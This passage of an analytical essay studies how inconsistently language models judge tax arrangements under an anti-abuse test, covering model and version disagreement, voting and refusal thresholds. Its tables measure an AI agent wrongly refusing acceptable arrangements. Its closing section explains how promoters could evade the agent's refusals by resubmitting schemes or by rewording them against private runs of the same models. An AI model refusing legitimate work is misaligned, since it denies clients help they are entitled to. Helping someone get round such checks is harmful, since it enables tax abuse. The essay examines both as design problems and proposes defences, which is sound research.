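The researchers also tested the effect of a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, had found that people are more willing to break a contract that includes one. Similarly, the clause raised the rate at which the models recommended breach by an average of 8.9 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4.1 (18.1 points), although Gemini had recommended breach about 18 times as often to begin with. A researcher who measured only how each model responds to changed facts would miss this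 difference in their initial rates.

Telling the model to act as the client's attorney, by contrast, affected each model differently. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's at 100%. Adding these changes to the basic rates would put Claude at about 28% and Gemini at about 50%, so GPT-5 and Claude would still be about 72 points apart. A user who doesn't know which model they're using can't predict which way this common instruction will shift the advice.

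Filevine, where Rizner works, published the paper and sells legal AI, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, a gap of 96 points is far too large to be due to chance. The decisions all concern one kind of dilemma, so their number is less impressive than it looks. Newer versions have since replaced the models.

Models can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an arrangement is abusive, just as they can about whether there was a breach. For example, two models might both find that the directors in the gold scheme met the conditions of the relief and that selling the gold immediately was abnormal, but disagree about whether anyone could reasonably defend the scheme.

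Unlike a judgment under section 207, advice about breach has no legally correct answer. The law requires damages for breaking a contract but largely leaves the choice to the parties, whereas section 207 gives a judge a test to apply. In *Silicon Formalism*, where the law determined the answer, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors and so never disagreed. Models would therefore probably agree more often about section 207 than about breach, at least if the prompt included the statute. An AI agent that has only a general instruction not to assist with abusive plans has less guidance, so its task is closer to the one in the breach study.

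### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the plain share of cases on which two models give the same verdict, can be misleading when most verdicts go one way. Suppose two models each judge the same 100 arrangements, each calls 90 of them abusive, and they agree on 84:

| | Model B: abusive | Model B: not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: abusive | 82 | 8 |
| Model A: not abusive | 8 | 2 |

Agreement of 84% sounds good. But if each model ignored the facts and answered "abusive" at random 90% of the time, they would still be expected to agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

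κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each model had called 50 arrangements abusive and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

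A low kappa matters in practice because a planner can choose between the models. In the table, model B clears only two of the ten arrangements that model A clears, but it clears eight others, so the planner can get 18 cleared instead of 10.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of chatbot answers and agreed about which was better on 22 of 29 questions (76%, with a kappa of 0.51). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the same kappa for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one benchmark, where its raw agreement was 85%, excluding ties.

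Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how the researcher defines chance agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on that baseline and on which cases and models the researcher includes. Two careful lawyers would both call nearly all of the UK panel's marketed schemes abusive, and kappa would count most of their agreement as chance, even though it was well reasoned. The same lawyers would probably have a higher kappa on a more balanced set. A researcher should therefore publish the full two-by-two table as well as kappa.

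### Whether published rules explain the differences

Models from different companies often agree about moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models on 100 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for more than two judges, and letting them reason first hardly changed it. Claude and GPT-5.5 had a kappa of about 0.84. These figures are averages, and agreement differed sharply between easy and hard scenarios. The breach study also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI models can be almost completely opposed on a particular issue.

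A shared written policy doesn't remove the disagreement either. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models, most of them small, judged the same items. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with Claude Haiku on 87.5% of them but with Gemini Flash on only 63%. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed verdicts on mostly different items for each model. In the 500-question study, too, the models were mostly unstable on different questions.

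AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. If these documents explained the differences between models, an adviser could read them and predict the verdicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. This fits the breach results, but GPT-5 was not among the models tested, and nobody seems to have traced its advice to a particular published rule.

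Five of the twelve were OpenAI models meant to follow the same Model Spec, and they still differed strongly on many requests. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept 26,295 such requests. The researchers designed the requests to expose conflicts, so the count doesn't measure how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the whole Model Spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude found problems in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and a version of kappa for three judges was 0.42.

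Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied because it contained nothing false, while Claude judged that leaving out two established theories broke the requirement to be factual. This dispute would be familiar to tax lawyers, because the response arguably satisfies the words of the rule but defeats its purpose.

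He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, found similar disagreement when five open-weight models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. But two models picked at random would still agree 80% of the time if one of the five dissented in half of the scenarios and none dissented in the rest.

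All five models tended to read the rules broadly, which He and colleagues compare to reading a statute for its purpose, but how strongly they did so varied with the model and the rule. The models that judged the ban on shoes gave more weight to the text. An adviser who knows how a model reads one rule therefore can't safely assume it will read section 207 the same way.

### New versions of the same model

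Even if an adviser knows which company's model will judge an arrangement, a new version may apply a different threshold. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review research papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and counted how many papers each model rated on the "accept" side of the scale. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. They reviewed the same sample of 24 papers with the same prompt, apart from a few reviews that Guo excluded:

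| Version of Claude Opus | Papers rated "accept" |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 82% |
| 4.7 | 46% |
| 4.8 | 54% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 5.5 | 12% |

Human reviewers chose "accept" in 31% of their reviews of these papers. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share of papers rated "accept" fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5. It fell by 53 points between an earlier and a later Gemini model on 60 papers. No paper moved from "reject" to "accept" in either comparison. When Guo ran the same version again on the original sample, at most five papers switched between "accept" and "reject". The share varied less across versions of OpenAI's models, ranging from 0% to 29%.

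The versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. In the earlier formula, a judge rejects an arrangement when *a* + *e* exceeds *t*. The new version had mostly changed *t*. After a similar update to the judge, a tax adviser could still tell which of two plans was riskier, but a plan that had been safely acceptable might now count as abusive.

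Guo tried to fix the threshold by telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

The newer version, Opus 5.5, also found more faults. Its criticisms, once rewritten in neutral language, listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. When Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had models rate only the written criticisms, using Opus 5.5's criticisms instead of Opus 4.6's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points. A new version could similarly call more steps of an arrangement "contrived or abnormal" and find more abuse, even if the law stayed the same. The effect might be smaller under section 207, because models rating a paper's quality have no statute to apply.

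Updates do not always make a model stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of model versions marked essays. How well the marks matched the reference marks also changed in at least four of the five pairs, although the researchers had predicted that updates would affect harshness but not this match. The match improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and worsened from 4.5 to 4.6, so the effect of one update is a poor guide to the effect of the next.

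The same version of a model seems to decide fairly consistently, at least over a few weeks. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini's new decisions on identical texts matched its earlier ones about 97% of the time. Naming the exact version would therefore solve much of the problem if providers kept old versions available. But a tax dispute can easily last longer than a version remains available. Suttle and Lillis lost access to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through their research, and had to repeat the original prompts on version 3.1 to make a valid comparison.

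### Arbitrary verdicts or reasonable disagreement

These differences can be seen as arbitrary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes the concern that if an outcome depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution happens to use, the decision is hard to justify on its merits and the individual bears the consequences. If one model refuses a client's arrangement and another clears it, the client could fairly object that the facts were the same.

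*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a moral or legal problem. They worry more about uniformity across a whole sector, because a person rejected by one employer might then be rejected by all the others. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing one algorithm makes such exclusion more likely. The argument applies only partly to tax, because someone refused by one AI agent can try another, but a taxpayer can't choose another tax authority. Variety among agents also helps the promoter of a contrived scheme, who needs only one of them to accept it.

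Models may also disagree because the question is hard. Canadian judges disagree about abuse too, and Holmes and Shiffrin would very likely have disagreed about the carpenter. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had people and models answer 14 questions about tendencies in legal reasoning. On the two most disputed questions, people agreed with one another only 51% and 53% of the time, and models agreed with people 48% and 54% of the time. Models agreed with people most on the five questions where people agreed most with one another. The results don't show how often the models agreed with one another, but they suggest that some disagreement comes from the questions themselves.

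The difficulty of the question does less to excuse disagreement between models about whether an arrangement is abusive under section 207, because the double reasonableness test already allows for different views about what is reasonable.

Courts have ways to settle their disagreements. The Supreme Court of Canada split 4–3 in *Lipson*, but the case still had one result, and lower courts had to follow the majority's reasoning. He et al. point out that appeals, precedent and established principles of interpretation limit ambiguity in the law, and that the usual methods of training models to follow written rules have no comparable safeguards. When two models disagree, neither has to follow the other's judgment, and the next version may disagree with both. Judges are also replaced, but usually a few at a time, and their successors inherit the precedents.

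For contracts, Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name a model before any dispute arises. Rizner suggests agreeing on a "model of record". Either approach would stop the parties from picking a favourable model once a dispute had begun. A taxpayer has no contract with HMRC, so Parliament or HMRC would have to name the model. Somebody would also have to keep that version running until the last dispute about the tax year's arrangements was over.

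## Making verdicts steadier

The simplest remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and act on the majority verdict. If a model calls an arrangement "abusive" in 70% of runs, the chance that most of 11 runs return "abusive" is

Σ<sub>k=6…11</sub> C(11, *k*) × 0.7<sup>k</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−k</sup> ≈ 92%,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of 11. Two advisers who each collect 11 votes get different verdicts 14% of the time, compared with 42% if each asks once.

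| Share of runs that return the commoner verdict | Two single answers differ | Two panels of 11 differ | Two panels of 101 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| 60% | 48% | 37% | 4% |
| 70% | 42% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Voting works well when the model already clearly favors one verdict. It helps little when the model is nearly undecided, and collecting more votes doesn't help at all when the model is evenly split.

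Voting also makes resubmission less useful. If an agent refuses an arrangement in 90% of runs, taking the majority of 11 runs at each attempt cuts the chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts from 65% to about 0.3%. If it refuses in 70% of runs, the chance falls only from 97% to 56%.

Eleven runs cost eleven times as much as one but are still cheap compared with an adviser's time. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) puts the running cost of a tax calculation at under $1 per question.

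A majority can still be wrong. If a model wrongly clears the gold scheme in 70% of runs, a majority vote will wrongly clear it 92% of the time. Voting over repeated runs of one wording also doesn't remove the effect of that wording. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same text, but answers "abusive" under only 70% of equivalent wordings. Two advisers who each run their own wording 11 times and take the majority will still disagree 42% of the time. If each instead runs 11 randomly chosen wordings once each and takes the majority, they will disagree 14% of the time.

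### Factors, decided cases and debate

Another remedy is to have the model judge the three main section 207 factors (policy, contrived steps and shortcomings) separately before it gives a verdict, so that an auditor can see which judgment changed between two runs.

Parliament assigned no weights to the factors, so somebody still has to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a model finds that each of the three factors points to abuse in 90% of runs, independently. It will return a verdict of "abusive" 97% of the time if two factors are enough, but only 73% of the time if all three are needed. The steadiness of the verdict therefore depends on the formula as well as the answers. A fixed formula would also turn the standard into a rule. If that rule required all three factors, a planner could avoid it by designing an arrangement that fails exactly one.

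The list may also help least with the steps models find hardest. In the Korean penalty cases, Choi and colleagues found that models generally identified the legal issue correctly but struggled to apply the law and reach a conclusion. This fits the 500-question study, where the opposite answers contained sound analysis but differed in the weight given to each argument.

Choi and colleagues also let models search for legal sources, because the models had often cited outdated or unverifiable ones. The models searched a collection of 100 precedents and about 4,000 statutory articles, either once or in at least three rounds.

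| Set-up | GPT-4.1: cases answered | GPT-4.1: right when it answered | o3: cases answered | o3: right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 64% | 66% | 100% | 65% |
| One search | 76% | 57% | 92% | 64% |
| Repeated searches | 97% | 63% | 99% | 64% |

Repeated searching raised GPT-4.1's F1 score from 0.65 to 0.76, but only because the model declined fewer cases. When it answered, it was right slightly less often than before. Searching did not help o3.

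Giving the models possible reasons helped much more. They chose from four options, two for each outcome, each with a plausible rationale. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 55% to 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66% to 80%, even though there were more options than before. But tax professionals had to prepare the rationales from decided cases, and for a new scheme nobody knows which reasons a court would adopt.

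On an earlier version of the benchmark with only 50 cases, the F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 when three copies of GPT-4o played the taxpayer, the tax authority and the judge. Repeated searching alone produced the same gain, but combining the two methods brought the score back to 0.72, so some of the improvement was probably luck. All these scores measure accuracy, and a method could raise accuracy without making individual verdicts steadier.

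Experiments on simulated judging give little reason to expect that instructions will make verdicts much steadier. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o kept following precedent even after Posner and Saran taught it legal realism, the theory that judges also respond to social and emotional context. In Rizner's work on breach of contract, telling models to act as the client's attorney shifted the judgments of two of them in opposite directions.

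The evidence on decided cases is mixed. Supplying precedents made little difference in Katz and Zamir's experiments, but precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. A likely explanation is that a precedent steadies a verdict when it settles the disputed point. The panel's opinion on gold bullion would probably steady verdicts on a scheme that used platinum, but it would have much less effect on verdicts about the circular loan to use old losses. Supplying all 25 of the panel's published opinions might also steady verdicts just by biasing the model against taxpayers, who lost in 24 of them.

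### Prediction from coded facts

A different approach leaves the verdict to a statistical model. Researchers read decided cases and record facts about each one as numbers, for example 1 if the money went round in a circle and 0 if it did not. They then fit a formula such as

*P*(abusive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)),

where each *x* is a coded fact and each *b* is a weight estimated from past outcomes. The same coded facts always give the same probability.

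Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar at the University of Toronto, co-founded Blue J, which has used machine learning in this way to predict how American courts will rule on economic substance. Blue J sells its predictions, so someone independent should check its accuracy figures, preferably on cases that courts decided after the company built the model.

The formula removes noise from how the facts are weighed but not from how they are coded. Suppose it gives an arrangement an 85% chance of being abusive, and the code for "contrived steps" adds 2 to the sum inside the brackets. If a second person codes the steps as normal, the probability drops to 43% and the verdict changes. Using a language model to code the facts would bring back the instability the formula was meant to remove, although researchers could measure it one fact at a time.

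The method also needs many decided cases on both sides. Canada may have enough to try it. Britain has only one published opinion for a taxpayer, which is too few for a statistical model to identify what acceptable arrangements have in common. A formula trained on real outcomes would also reproduce flaws in how courts decide, such as any effect of the judge's background that happened to correlate with a coded fact.

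### Translating rules into programs

Where the law consists of rules, a language model can translate them into a program once, and ordinary software can then apply the program to every case. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, tested this on four commercial contracts and 400 simulated events, such as a shipment that needs a price. Their system was right 99.5% of the time. Models that reread the contract for each event scored between 58% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) and 83% (GPT-5.2 with reasoning). On a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, the system scored 98%, and none of those models scored above 46%.

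Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that sells the system, and they tested it on contracts it already handles. Still, the gap is large. The models almost never got the arithmetic wrong, and their most common mistake was applying a correct calculation to the wrong branch of the contract. The new system made only two errors, both by the small language model that chooses which clause to run and passes it the facts.

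Jurayj and colleagues tried the same idea on American tax law. They had models calculate the tax bills of 100 invented households to the nearest dollar, using nine sections of the federal tax code that had been edited to remove ambiguity. Each cell gives the number of right, wrong and missing answers.

| Method | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model calculates the tax directly | 56, 44, 0 | 76, 24, 0 |
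| The model writes a program for the law and the facts | 75, 15, 10 | 53, 13, 34 |
| Experts supply the program for the law and similar worked cases | 81, 13, 6 | 86, 9, 5 |
| The model calculates twice and answers only if the results match | 41, 17, 42 | 73, 9, 18 |

o3 did better when it wrote its own program, but GPT-5 did not, and its programs often failed to run. Both models did best when experts had already translated the statute into a program, which is expensive to do for a whole tax code.

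An anti-abuse test is harder to translate than any of these rules. A program that checked only the conditions of the relief could clear the gold scheme every time. To apply section 207, it would need a person or a language model to supply an input such as whether the scheme is contrived. Programs may be more useful for finding the gaps that schemes exploit. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code under only one of three prompting strategies. The study recommends using language models to translate the statute and logic software to look for the conflict.

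### Checking the description for contradictions

Some verdicts are unreliable because the description of the arrangement is faulty. A client's file might contain one statement that the directors sold the gold immediately and another that they kept it for a year. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted such contradictions into American tax cases, for example by adding that a couple filed jointly to a case that already described them as filing separately. They then asked six models to calculate the tax bill and allowed them to decline.

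The four models that were accurate on clean cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they gave roughly the same answer as in the original case, without flagging a problem. But when Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only to check whether the facts were consistent, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Adding this check as one extra call, and declining to answer when it found a conflict, raised the rate of declining to between 70% and 83% for all six models and lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

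Running a model three times was a poor substitute for the check, because disagreement between the runs revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. A model can therefore give a steady verdict on facts that can't all be true. The check was weaker on conflicts that depend on a legal test, such as whether a child counts as a dependant. The four accurate models flagged 30% to 59% of these. The check was also useless for finding missing facts, because the models reported something missing in 80% of the clean cases. An adviser could sensibly add the check before asking about abuse, but it will not settle whether selling gold at once is abnormal.

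### Acting only on clear cases

None of these remedies makes a close verdict dependable, so an agent might do better not to act on close verdicts. It could refuse to help only when nearly all verdicts across repeats, wordings and models are "abusive", and otherwise help or refer the arrangement to a person. The double reasonableness test already builds an egregiousness threshold into the question, and this rule would add another for the answers.

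The last row of the table of tax calculations shows a basic version of this, in which GPT-5 answered only when two calculations matched. This cut its wrong answers from 24 to 9 and left 18 cases unanswered. A match is strong evidence that a tax bill is right, because two wrong calculations will rarely produce the same figure by accident. But there is only one wrong verdict on whether an arrangement is abusive, so two wrong verdicts always match, and the agent needs many more than two answers.

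Rizner recommends checking high-stakes advice with several systems. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. An agent could combine the two ideas by putting four equivalent wordings of a question to three models, five times each, for a total of 60 answers. It would refuse if at least 57 answers were "abusive", help if at most three were, and refer every other case to a person.

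Suppose advisers submit 100 arrangements, 20 of them abusive. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the 60 answers as independent.

| Long-run share of "abusive" answers | Abusive arrangements | Acceptable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | 1 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 0 | 50 |

On average, the agent gives a definite verdict on about 66 of the 100, refusing 14 and helping with 53 (figures are rounded). A person has to look at the other 33 or 34, about seven of which are abusive. If nobody is available and the agent helps with those too, it ends up helping with between seven and eight of the 20 abusive arrangements.

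The next table compares that version, in which the agent helps unless it refuses, with two simpler procedures. The last column shows how many arrangements the agent would refuse on one submission and accept on another.

| The agent refuses if | Abusive ones refused (of 20) | Acceptable ones refused (of 80) | Treated differently when submitted twice (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is "abusive" | 17.4 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
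| More than half of 60 answers are | 18.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| At least 57 of 60 answers are | 12.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Majority voting makes the treatment much more consistent but results in as many refusals of acceptable arrangements as a single answer does. The threshold avoids most of those refusals but lets through about five more abusive arrangements than a single answer does. On these numbers, the threshold is worthwhile unless letting an abusive arrangement through is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing an acceptable one. If only 20 arrangements in 1,000 were abusive and the pattern of answers stayed the same, it would have to be about 20 times as bad.

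The threshold is no better than majority voting at treating the same arrangement consistently. It only changes which arrangements are treated inconsistently. If an arrangement draws "abusive" in 95% of answers, the agent refuses it 65% of the time, so two clients who submit it get different treatment 46% of the time. With single answers, that would happen less than 10% of the time. A planner who submitted the arrangement ten times would almost certainly avoid a refusal at least once.

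If the agent keeps a record of its verdicts, it can return the earlier one when it recognises an arrangement it has already judged, instead of collecting 60 new answers. Referring doubtful cases to a person stops an arrangement just under the threshold from passing automatically. But it creates a second cut-off, between helping and referring, and people's judgments vary too, as the Canadian judges' votes show.

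In practice the answers will not be independent, because each model has its own bias. With 20 answers each, any model that returns "not abusive" more than three times blocks a refusal by itself. Replacing the most lenient model with a stricter version could therefore suddenly turn many acceptances into refusals, so whoever runs the agent has to keep the model versions fixed as well as the threshold.

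An agent that only has to choose between refusing and helping can stop at the fourth "not abusive" answer instead of always making all sixty calls per arrangement. With the invented numbers, it would need about 14 calls on average. Confidentiality may be a bigger problem than the number of calls, since the client's plans would go to three companies.

### Objections to relying on agreement

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models that all agree on a contested principle could be more troubling than models that disagree, because the agreement would suggest that only one reading is possible. They use "ambiguity collapse" for when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it and the procedures they would use. Their example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts". A yes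 or no answer about the Bible hides the fact that it is a borderline case.

This is a serious objection to using a model's answer as the meaning of "abusive". It has less force against a procedure that treats disagreement as a reason not to act, and their own example of good practice works similarly. The objection still applies when 60 answers agree although informed people would not, which is a plain legal error under the double reasonableness test. Researchers can look for this error with the circular loan. If nearly every answer were "abusive", the agreement would hide a doubt that the tax authority itself has published. The agent could also give the client the best argument for the arrangement along with its refusal, so that whoever reviews the decision sees more than a vote count.

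Models may also agree because they learned the same mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that many products depend on models built by a few well-resourced companies. If three models each wrongly call 10% of acceptable arrangements abusive, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on one acceptable arrangement in 1,000. If all three share half of each model's mistakes, they will be wrong together on about 50 in 1,000. Adding votes does not correct shared mistakes. In 17 of o3's matching pairs of tax calculations, both answers were wrong.

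A researcher can measure shared mistakes by running the whole panel on arrangements known to be acceptable and counting how often it reaches the threshold. Contrived but acceptable arrangements, such as the interest partly assigned to a tax haven, are the most useful, because models that all associate tax havens with abuse would probably all misjudge them. People who hear appeals should form their own view before they see the panel's verdict.

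The last objection is that a published threshold encourages promoters to design schemes that only just pass it. A promoter whose scheme gets the verdict "abusive" in 99% of answers can run the same models privately and edit the scheme until the share falls to 90%. An agent that helps with every unsettled case will then accept the scheme 86% of the time.

Some of this planning is harmless or even welcome, because a promoter who lowers the score by giving the new company real money, or by making the directors bear a real cost, has made the arrangement less artificial. Planning is a problem when the promoter changes only the description. The agent can make it harder to lower the score this way by drawing its wordings at random from a large unpublished set and by first rewriting every description in a standard form. Keeping the wordings secret does little harm to honest advisers, because they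 can still know the threshold and submit their plans. Keeping the threshold secret as well would bring back the complaint about lack of notice. A promoter who gets past the agent gains only its help, since HMRC can still challenge the arrangement.
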